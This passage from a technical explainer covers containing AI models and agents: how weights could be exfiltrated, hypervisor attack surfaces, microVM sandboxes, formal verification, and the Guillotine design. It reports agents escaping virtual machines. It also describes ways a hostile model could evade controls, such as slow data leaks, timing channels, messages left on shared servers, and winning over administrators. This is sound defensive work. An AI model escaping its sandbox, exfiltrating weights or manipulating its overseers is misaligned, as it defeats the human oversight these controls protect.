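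A thief who used the whole cap would leave no room for real answers, and customers would soon complain. Slower leaks are harder to notice. A commenter in that discussion imagined a thief hiding 128 bytes in each user's session. At 10 million sessions a month, leaking the terabyte would take 65 years. At a billion sessions a month, it would take about eight months, or two weeks if the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 16. Monitoring for hidden data therefore becomes more important as a service grows.

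Operators can lower the cap by compressing real answers, since text compresses much better than weights. To lower it further, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that a weaker model outside the protected zone write the full answer and ask the strongest model inside only questions whose replies take very few bits. In the example, Gateway would run the weaker model, and Serve would send it only those short replies.

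A cap does little against *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model only approximates the original, but training it doesn't require the original's weights. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes and could be sent under the cap in just over an hour, and each answer could be a legitimate reply to a paying customer. Defences therefore have to focus on accounts, for example by verifying customers' identities, limiting how much each may request and looking for groups of accounts that act together.

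### RAND's security levels and current practice

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
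| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The levels describe a goal rather than a particular technology, so buying confidential accelerators is not enough to reach one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out detailed controls for the highest level, including the physical limit on outgoing data. It states that this limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and it requires other controls in other cases.

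Developers disclose little about how they protect weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data, citing a 2025 document from the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced network restrictions designed to contain agents. These restrictions would also leave fewer routes for moving stolen weights out. To judge how well a developer's limit on outgoing data protects its weights, outsiders would need to know the data rate allowed, the size of the model and whether the limit covers every route out.

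## How strong the hypervisor boundary is

Labels, placement rules and brokers on the host all depend on guests being unable to break out of their virtual machines. A guest that escapes can usually bypass them. In August 2026, Trail of Bits reported that an AI agent had escaped a standard virtual machine three times, even after updates. Operators therefore need to reduce the amount of code a guest can attack and plan for an agent that escapes anyway.

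### The code a guest can attack

On a Linux host that uses KVM, an attacker inside a guest can look for flaws in five places:

| Part | What it does | What a flaw could give the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Processor virtualization code | Handles the guest's exits and second-level page tables, inside the host's kernel | Control of the host |
| Virtual machine monitor | Sets up the guest and runs it as a process | Control of that process |
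| Emulated devices | Carry out disk, network and other requests, usually inside the monitor | Control of the monitor's process |
| Rest of the host's kernel | Gives the monitor files, memory and network access | Control of the host |
| Management tools | Start, label, move and stop guests | Control of every host they manage |

An attacker who takes over the monitor still has only that process's rights, which sVirt's labels may restrict further. To control the host, the attacker normally needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the processor virtualization code doesn't need a second one, because that code already runs in the kernel.

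Emulated devices are hard to write safely because a hostile guest controls their input. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites past flaws in QEMU's emulated Cirrus graphics card and NE2000 network card. Both are old PC devices that an AI agent doesn't need.

A guest normally cannot call the management tools directly, but the tools may read names, logs or disk images that the guest controls.

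### How microVMs shrink the target

Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller monitor. Its developers at Amazon reported in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU. They wrote it in Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. A guest gets little more than a disk, a network card, a vsock and a serial console. The developers measured start times under 125 milliseconds and found that the monitor used less than 5 MB of memory. Ghosh puts boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is still fast enough to give every job its own guest.

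Kata Containers runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine and works with existing container tools. The size of its attack surface depends on which virtual machine monitor the operator chooses. Edera, which sells a competing product, points out that Kata uses QEMU by default. gVisor instead puts a program that imitates the Linux kernel between the container and the host. This program handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only some to the real kernel.

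In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products with their default settings on one server. They ran a short Python data-analysis script 100 times in each and counted the different *system calls*, or requests to the host's kernel, that the isolation software made. They also checked whether a filter limited which calls the software could make, and ran 28 probes for details of the host that a guest should not be able to read.

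| Product | Isolation software | Different system calls made | System calls the filter permits | Host details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 1 |
| E2B | Firecracker (microVM) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | Imitation kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| Daytona | Ordinary container | 62 | No filter | 10 |

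The filter matters more than the number of calls the monitor makes in normal use, because a hijacked monitor can try any call the filter permits. A leaked processor model or kernel version also helps an attacker choose an exploit, and a leaked disk serial number could reveal that two agents share a host.

These figures measure how much code an attacker can reach, not how many flaws it contains. libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat this as a lack of evidence about its security, since they found no academic study of it and no project that fuzzes it (feeds it malformed input to expose flaws). None of the three microVM monitors had continuous public fuzzing. The study excludes management tools and side channels.

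Default settings can reduce the benefit of a small monitor. Arrakis's standard image let programs in the guest create their own virtual machines, which exposes more of the processor virtualization code. Changing the monitor doesn't remove a flaw in KVM itself, because Firecracker and QEMU both depend on it. Guan and colleagues found that device passthrough can rule out a minimal monitor.

### Memory and convenience

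The monitor's few megabytes are a small part of the memory a guest needs, which also has to hold the guest's own kernel, the agent program and whatever tools the agent runs. *TideSand* (2026) measured running agents and found that they use the processor in bursts but keep their memory between bursts. A host can easily give idle processor time to another guest, but reclaiming memory is harder.

*TenonAgent* (2026) tested Firecracker guests on hosts limited to 8, 12 or 16 GB of memory. An "eager" scheduler completed only 20 to 70% of attempts because of severe competition for memory. TenonAgent avoids this by reclaiming memory from guests that are waiting for the language model and using it to run other agents' tools.

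The host has trouble choosing which memory to reclaim. An agent program that is waiting for the model will need its data again, while a tool that has finished will not, but both kinds of memory look equally idle from outside. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, solve this by having the guest report the difference:

1. The guest's kernel gives the agent program one region of memory and each tool a separate region.
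2. When the agent program has been waiting for the model for a short time, a helper in the guest asks the hypervisor to move the program's region to disk.
3. When the model finishes its reasoning, the helper asks for the region back, so that the agent program can resume without delay.
4. When a tool ends, the helper asks the hypervisor to discard that tool's region.

Wu and colleagues replayed recordings of three coding agents on six tasks, with only one recording per agent for each task. Tide cut memory use over time by 45% for OpenCode, 41% for OpenClaude and 34% for Codex, while the agent programs took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively. The memory savings exclude memory already in use when each replay began, so the saving for a whole guest is smaller.

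Tide relies on reports from an untrusted guest, but a false report should do little harm. The hypervisor looks up the reported addresses in its own tables, so a hijacked guest can discard its own memory but not another guest's. A hijacked guest can also refuse to give memory back, so operators still need to limit each guest's memory. The channel between guest and hypervisor also adds code that an attacker could target.

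For people who run agents on their own computers, inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle to sandboxing than memory. In Prasakis's informal survey, 35 of the 68 agent users had never used a sandbox. Of those, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 who had used one, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files.

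SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built in response, automatically shares the user's current folder, forwards network ports and carries over the login for the agent. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes both passed 19 of 23 tests for such features, while three other microVM products passed 12. Prasakis also designed the tests, which check whether a feature exists, not how easy it is to use.

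The convenient features also weaken the boundary. An agent in SideKernel can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder, and can open a port on the user's computer to a malicious service. SideKernel can block nearly all outgoing traffic, but it does not yet let users choose which sites to allow, so a developer who needs to install packages has to turn the block off.

### Planning for an escape

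Patching has to be fast, but operators often don't watch its slowest step, which is getting a fix into the products built on the isolation software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw, while products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. E2B's self-hosted edition had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable agent can start studying it at once. Operators should therefore measure the time from a fix's publication until the last host is running it.

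Replacing a host's kernel usually requires restarting the host. Agent jobs are often short, so the scheduler can stop sending new jobs to a host, wait for the current ones to end, and then restart it. Long training runs have to save a checkpoint or move to another host.

Removing a device protects against every flaw in it, including unreported flaws that patching cannot fix. An agent that runs code and sends its requests to a broker needs a disk and a vsock. It does not need graphics, sound, USB or nested virtual machines, and may not need a network card. Removing devices reduces compatibility, since some software relies on the missing hardware.

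An outer layer limits the damage if the virtual machine fails. Suppose an agent escapes its guest with probability *p*, and an agent that has escaped then gets past the outer layer with probability *q*. The chance that it does both is

*pq*

If both are 10%, the agent gets past both layers 1% of the time. But *q* must be estimated for an agent that already controls the host. For a firewall on that host, *q* is close to 1, because the agent can switch it off. A filter on a network card or switch has a lower *q*, particularly if it runs different software, so that one flaw cannot defeat both layers. When OpenAI moved its evaluation jobs to microVMs, it also planned cluster-wide network controls independent of the sandbox.

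Operators can also rebuild hosts from a clean image on a schedule. If an operator rebuilds a host every *T* hours and an agent takes it over at a random moment, the agent keeps control for *T*/2 hours on average, or 12 hours with daily rebuilds. Rebuilding makes it harder for an agent to keep control for long, but it does not recover data the agent has already sent elsewhere and may not remove changes to the host's firmware. These hosts should therefore hold no long-lived passwords and only the data their current guests need.

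### How much assurance is enough

*Assurance* is the strength of the evidence that a system enforces its rules. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, grades assurance from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing, and EAL7 requires formal, mathematical methods.

Two groups at IBM disagreed in 2005 about how much assurance a hypervisor needs. Sailer and colleagues designed sHype for EAL4 and argued that secure hypervisors on ordinary hardware need not aim for the highest assurance levels. Earlier projects had aimed higher, but their cost was justified only for specialised uses with very high security requirements.

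Karger set the required level according to who uses the system and what it holds, following US military practice:

| Who uses the system | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| Everyone has clearance for its most sensitive data | EAL4 or below |
| Everyone has some clearance, but not always the highest | EAL5 |
| Some users lack clearance for some of the data, with no minimum clearance | EAL6 or higher |

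Karger reserved the term "high assurance" for EAL6 and above. IBM's own PR/SM, which divides a mainframe into partitions, had reached EAL5, but only for configurations in which the partitions shared nothing. The purpose of sHype was controlled sharing, so this precedent offered it little support.

Karger also wanted a hypervisor to do more than permit or refuse a connection. He thought that even at EAL4 it should provide a shared file store where a highly sensitive guest can read less sensitive data but not write to it. In the example cluster, Train could then read packages that a less trusted guest maintains but could not put weights in the store. The overlap rule in sHype's simple type enforcement cannot express this one-way access.

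An agent is a user without clearance for the weights, so a host that runs both Store and Agent-1 belongs in Karger's strictest group. If a conflict set keeps them on separate hosts, the host with Store and Train needs less assurance, as does a host that runs only agents and contains nothing valuable. This fits Sailer and colleagues' advice to use separate machines where isolation matters most. But Karger counts a whole network as one system, so whatever connects the two groups of hosts needs the higher assurance.

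For hosts that hold model weights and also run agents, Karger's standard is now a better guide than medium assurance. The case for medium assurance depended on stronger assurance being expensive to build and few attackers being able to find new hypervisor flaws. AI agents can now do some of the work of finding those flaws, and formal verification is becoming cheaper.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program matches a precise description of what it should do. Unlike a test, which checks particular cases, a proof covers every case the description includes. A program called a proof assistant checks each logical step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

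The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel that can also run virtual machines. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the original proof, which has grown to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of C. They wrote an abstract specification of the kernel, then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. This rules out crashes and undefined behaviour in the verified code.

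A kernel that matches its specification can still leak data if the specification allows it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that later proofs therefore established that seL4 enforces its access rules and protects confidentiality and integrity. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) adds that the proofs extend to the compiled program, so a compiler error cannot silently invalidate them. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts.

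seL4 is easier to verify because it does so little. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* points out that complex work such as memory management takes place outside the kernel, where the proof does not apply. When seL4 runs a virtual machine, the software that emulates its devices is outside too. A flaw there could give an attacker that software's permissions, and the proved kernel would limit the damage to what those permissions allow.

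SeKVM, a research version of KVM from Columbia University, applies a similar idea to Linux. Its developers moved control of guests' memory into a small core and proved that the core protects the guests. The proof doesn't cover the rest of KVM and Linux, but that code no longer has free access to guests' memory.

Amazon has brought this approach into commercial use. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, credits seL4 and SeKVM among its inspirations. The engine is a small program beneath Amazon's hypervisor that controls the second-level page tables, so the rest of the hypervisor cannot read a guest's memory directly. It now runs on all of Amazon's cloud machines with Graviton5 processors. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which establish two main security properties:

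- *Confidentiality:* an observer cannot learn a guest's private state, except through flows of information that the specification permits.
- *Integrity:* an operation on one guest does not change another guest's private state.

The proof also shows that the verified operations do what their specification requires and always finish without memory errors. It covers creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, and some error and trap handling. It does not yet cover management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Accelerators normally connect as PCI devices, so for a training job the proof leaves out a large part of the boundary.

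Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware among the proof's assumptions. A processor flaw could therefore break the isolation without contradicting the proof. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, but until it does, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of them.

seL4's proofs also don't cover the timing of kernel operations, so two guests could still communicate through a shared cache. Amazon deals with this separately by never letting different customers' virtual machines share a core's closest caches, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*.

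A proof about the hypervisor also cannot correct an administrator's mistake, such as a label that is too broad.

### AI and the cost of proofs

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and few organisations could afford a similar one. AI is reducing the labour required. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to write proofs for seL4. They tested it on 660 theorems whose human proofs they had kept out of the training data, and it proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier attempt, which used GPT-4, proved 27.06% of a different selection of 340 theorems. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a trained model with automatic tools that repair its failed steps. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark.

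Errors in these attempts are harmless because the proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow. But people had already written the specification and supporting theorems and shown that a proof existed. Someone verifying a new hypervisor has to decide what to prove and how to divide it into manageable parts.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) comes closer to that task. In work by Tobias Philipp, a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, including programs for encrypted connections. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the software by hand would have, but the proofs missed several critical defects. A prover checks only the properties somebody has written down, so people still have to review the specification and test the finished system.

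The largest reported saving in human work comes from translating a textbook from one proof language to another, an easier task because a textbook has none of the hardware details that make a hypervisor difficult. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements with about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

For an operator who needs to patch quickly, maintaining a proof may matter more than writing it. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, identifies maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs, because a small change to a program can break many of them. An operator with an urgent fix must then either run unproved code or leave a known flaw in place while experts repair the proof. Checking a finished proof takes little time. A laptop could check a quarter of a million lines for Amazon's engine in half an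 hour. If AI can repair the broken steps in hours, an operator could install the fix with its proof intact.

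## Guillotine: a design with separate processors for the model

A guest can learn about a hypervisor by timing the caches they share, even if the hypervisor's code has been formally verified. Guillotine, a design that Mickens and colleagues proposed in 2025, would remove that sharing. The AI model would have its own processor cores and memory, and the hypervisor would run on other cores that the model's software cannot reach. Guillotine is the most thorough redesign for a hostile model, but it has no prototype or measurements.

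The attacker in this design is a trained model in deployment. It might study its confinement to find a way out, or try to make itself more capable without limit. The design does not cover training jobs.

### Two sets of cores

*Model cores* run the model's software, including its operating system if it has one. *Hypervisor cores* run only the hypervisor. Each set has its own caches and main memory, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The design therefore does not need second-level page tables to keep the two apart.

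Control wires run in one direction. Through them, a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, read or change its registers, and run it one instruction at a time
- read and write the memory of a paused core
- clear its caches and predictors, where a model might hide information for its own later use
- cut its power.

A model core has no such power over a hypervisor core. It can only write a request to a small region of shared memory and send an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core check that region.

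The hypervisor also locks the pages that hold the model's program code. The model core then cannot change this code or run code from anywhere else, so the model cannot run new code that it writes. Apple's chips protect their operating systems in a similar way. Mickens and colleagues expect the extra hardware to be cheap.

Despite the lock, a model with access to an interpreter such as Python's could still run new programs, because the interpreter reads scripts as data. Weights are also data, and Mickens and colleagues want to lock the pages that hold them. But a model in use keeps most of its weights in the GPU's memory, which the model core's page lock does not cover. The lock would also hinder coding agents, which compile and run programs. In the example cluster, Serve could move to a Guillotine machine, but Agent-1 would have to stay in an ordinary guest elsewhere.

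### One request through a port

A *port* is a permission to use one particular device. Suppose Serve needs a document from a database, and the hypervisor has granted it a port for the network card:

1. Serve's software writes the details of its request into the shared memory, then writes to the port's address, which interrupts a hypervisor core. The interrupt hardware limits how often this can happen, so a flood of requests cannot tie up the hypervisor.
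2. The hypervisor core reads the request, logs it and decides whether it is reasonable.
3. If it is, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself and contacts the database over an encrypted connection.
4. It puts the reply in the shared memory and interrupts the model core that asked.

Requests to the GPU take the same route, so device passthrough is impossible. Guillotine therefore checks every request, whereas sHype checked only when guests set up a connection. The hypervisor core makes the encrypted connection itself, so it can also read what the model sends, unless the model has disguised it.

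### Six isolation levels and seven administrators

Administrators supervise the machine from a control console, which has its own wires to the hypervisor cores. They can choose among six levels:

| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses the ports it has | |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Change the settings |
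| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that staff can examine them | Restore the ports |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the systems around them | Impossible |

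The hypervisor can make isolation stricter but cannot relax it. At least five of the seven administrators must agree to relax isolation, and at least three must agree to tighten it. A model that has deceived or bribed four of them cannot loosen its restrictions, and the other three can still shut it down. If it has won over five, it can loosen its restrictions, and the remaining two are too few to shut it down.

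The same rule lets any three administrators take a service offline, and the other four cannot then bring it back. That may be acceptable for a reversible step, but the rule as written also lets three people destroy a data centre, so operators would be wise to require more votes for levels 5 and 6.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called *heartbeats*. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to level 4, so a model gains nothing by cutting the hypervisor off from its administrators. A loose cable would also trigger level 4, and five people would have to agree to restart the service. Cutting the power at level 4 also erases ordinary memory, which may hold evidence of what went wrong. Level 3 preserves that memory, so administrators who have the choice should normally use level 3 first.

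### Why the hypervisors refuse one another

When a Guillotine hypervisor opens a network connection, it presents a certificate, signed by an AI regulator, that identifies it as the host of a potentially dangerous model. An ordinary server can then treat the connection with suspicion. If the receiver is another Guillotine hypervisor, it refuses the connection so that models cannot work together to improve each other.

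This reverses sHype's rule that two guests may communicate if they share a type. In Guillotine, every machine effectively has the same label, and machines with that label may not connect to each other. Guillotine's rule resembles a conflict set, but applies to connections instead of placement. Its advantage is that it works between companies with no common policy, as long as they accept the same certificates.

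Like any pairwise rule, it does not cover indirect paths, so two models could leave each other messages on an ordinary server that both are allowed to contact. The rule also provides no way to recognise a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, because that machine has no Guillotine certificate. A model too large for one machine would need an exception or a separate set of links to work.

### What separate cores are known to prevent

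Other researchers have built and measured systems with part of this design. *SplitX*, by Landau, Ben-Yehuda and Gordon, had already suggested running guests and hypervisors on different cores, though its aim was speed.

In *Quarantine*, Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues (2023) moved most of Linux's KVM hypervisor to its own cores on existing Intel processors. They concluded that this stops 24 of the 27 known attacks that exploit work a processor does ahead of time. It added 11.2% to the average time on a benchmark of basic operating-system tasks. Ubuntu's standard patches against individual attacks nearly doubled the time on the same kind of test, so separate cores can slow older processors less than the patches do.

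*Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) applied the idea to confidential virtual machines. Of more than 30 flaws disclosed since 2018, it found only two with demonstrated leaks between cores in a typical cloud, and one of those leaked fewer than 10 bits an hour. In the paper's Arm prototype, a single host core could serve 63 guest cores doing heavy computation, but an emulated network card had up to twice the latency and 30 to 70% less throughput. Direct access to a virtual function recovered most of the lost speed, but Guillotine forbids virtual functions.

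Guillotine goes further than these prototypes by also separating the outer caches and main memory. This separation removes a class of side channels, including undiscovered ones. But a model can still time the replies to its requests, and might infer from the delays what the hypervisor checks.

A bigger gap is that the hypervisor's wires for pausing and inspecting lead to the model cores, not to the GPUs, which do most of a model's computation. The hypervisor treats the GPU as one more device behind a port. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting a separate checking processor on the accelerator's data path, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor is meant to let developers prove how they use their chips, but its position is better than that of Guillotine's hypervisor for supervising a model's computation.

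Both designs require new chips. Ordinary processors lack the separate memory and one-way control wires that Guillotine needs, although *Governed MCP* (2026) describes it as running on them. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, security features in accelerators take years to develop, and buyers have to involve the makers during chip design. Airlock needs only features that chipmakers have already specified. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a more modest change, in which the chip slows AI workloads and software cannot override this. Throttling could give administrators a step between levels 2 and 3.

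### Which workloads could wait for a check

Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* argues that passing all device traffic through hypervisor cores could create a severe bottleneck, which the proposal does not address. The objection is fair, although it comes from a competitor, and measurements of similar systems give a rough idea of the performance overhead.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Network Requirements for GPU API Remoting in AI Applications*, sent every GPU call through a proxy program. In one arrangement, the application and the proxy communicated through shared memory on the same machine, much as Guillotine's cores would. The models were small and old by today's standards:

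| Task on an NVIDIA A100 | No proxy | Basic proxy | Optimised proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an image | 5,093 ms | 5,176 ms | 5,099 ms |
| GPT-2, batch of 512 | 385 ms | 425 ms | 390 ms |
| GPT-2, batch of one | 84 ms | 164 ms | 66 ms |
| One training step of BERT | 29 ms | 56 ms | 28 ms |

With the basic proxy, the application waited for a reply to each call, which nearly doubled the time for short tasks. The optimised version sent most calls without waiting and answered simple queries locally. Some tasks then ran faster than with no proxy, because the application could prepare the next call while the GPU worked.

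This proxy forwarded calls without judging them. A Guillotine hypervisor has to approve each request before the device acts, although the model's software could queue further requests in the meantime. If a step needs *n* requests and each check takes *c* seconds, one hypervisor core needs *nc* seconds per step. The checks can mostly overlap with the GPU's work if

*nc* ≤ *t*

where *t* is the time the GPU needs for the step.

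*Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors* (Maczan, 2026) provides a plausible value for *c*. WebGPU, which lets web pages use a graphics processor, validates every command for safety. On one widely used graphics interface, submitting a command took 24 to 36 microseconds. A small language model needed 564 commands per token, which take 13.5 milliseconds at 24 microseconds each. NVIDIA's own software produced a token in 5.4 milliseconds on the same GPU, though it used lower-precision arithmetic. Checking would therefore slow this model to well under half its speed. A server that takes 50 milliseconds per step, because its model is larger or it answers many users at once, could run the same checks while the GPU computes, with almost no added delay. GIFT's low overhead also suggests that checking can add little delay, since its monitor applies fixed rules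 to GPU programs too.

WebGPU checks whether a command is safe to run, but not what it is for. Omega's policy checks on agents' tool calls took about 40 milliseconds each. At that speed, 564 checks per token would take 23 seconds. But an agent in Airlock's tests opened about 15 connections during an 86-second task, and checking all of them would add only 0.6 seconds.

Guillotine could therefore suit a busy model server, provided that the hypervisor applies simple, fixed rules to GPU commands and uses slower checks only for network messages, files and tool calls. It is much less suitable for a service that must answer one user very quickly. It would slow large training runs the most, because their accelerators constantly exchange data.

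Serving software is also moving in the opposite direction. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that CPU delays already compound when several GPUs serve a model together. *Blink* (2026) removes the CPU from the serving path and lets the GPU schedule its own work, a gain that a developer would give up by adopting Guillotine.

### The detector that nobody has specified

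Guillotine relies on a detector to identify misbehaviour before it can respond. The design treats the detector as a black box and includes it in the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues suggest several detection methods, including filtering prompts and answers, or examining the model's internal calculations and altering or interrupting those that lead towards harm. They accept that the best method depends on the model.

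Edera argues that this undermines the claim that the containment system is general, since each new kind of model may need its own monitoring. The ports and the off switch would still work for any model, so the objection applies only to the detector. But without a good detector, the hypervisor would approve harmful requests that look reasonable. The *SL5 Standard* also warns that an attacker can combine individually authorised operations to steal data, which a detector that judges one request at a time would miss.

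People can also fail at this point, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the evaluation continue after an alert. Guillotine's levels would have given the staff more ways to respond without giving them any further reason to do so.

### The case for acting early

Mickens and colleagues conceded in 2025 that they could only speculate about the harm a model with human-level abilities might do, because no such model existed. They argued for starting work anyway, noting that scientists had warned about climate change decades before the public paid attention, and that social media companies had known of their products' harms but given them low priority. Their argument is stronger for hardware because chips take years to develop, so a design begun after a disaster will arrive too late to prevent the next one.

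The *Guillotine* paper also calls for laws requiring Guillotine-style systems for the most dangerous models, such as those the EU's AI Act classes as a systemic risk. Regulators could read the source code to confirm that the model uses ports, request attestation from running machines, and visit data centres to inspect the hardware and the kill switches, as inspectors do under nuclear treaties. In return, a *safe harbour* clause would reduce the legal liability of a company that followed the rules but still caused harm.

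According to Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), Guillotine is meant to address the lack of robust technical means to enforce many proposed AI safety policies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is fairly hopeful about the software half of such a system, and suggests that securing a hypervisor for this purpose may be easier than it looks. This is partly because it may be possible to formally verify a small hypervisor, and partly because the work would also protect model weights, something many governments already want to do.

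Requiring the full design by law would be premature, however. No company could comply until somebody made the chips, and nobody has shown that the design works at an acceptable speed. Fixing the details early could also lock in mistakes, such as the ban on new executable code, which would exclude coding agents. Edera similarly doubts that fixed containment can keep up with new kinds of AI. A law could instead require results, such as an off switch outside the model's reach and a complete log of its outside connections, and let developers choose the hardware.

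Edera also questions whether a threat model that calls for burning down buildings is realistic. Its objection to fire and flooding is reasonable, but operators could adopt the first four levels without the last two. Its doubt about hostile models is harder to defend after the breakouts at OpenAI and the escapes that Trail of Bits reported.

Edera's other main objection is that an agent can do damage through the access it has been given. This applies to every design that lets a model do useful work. Even a model that only writes emails can persuade people to act for it, and running it on separate cores does not prevent that.

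Edera likes the design's simplicity. A machine that runs a single model does not need a hypervisor that schedules competing guests, shares memory among them or emulates devices for many operating systems. Developers could build a smaller hypervisor for today's processors by giving each model server a whole machine. They would lose the separate memory and the one-way wires, but they would have much less code to verify and would not have to wait for a new chip.
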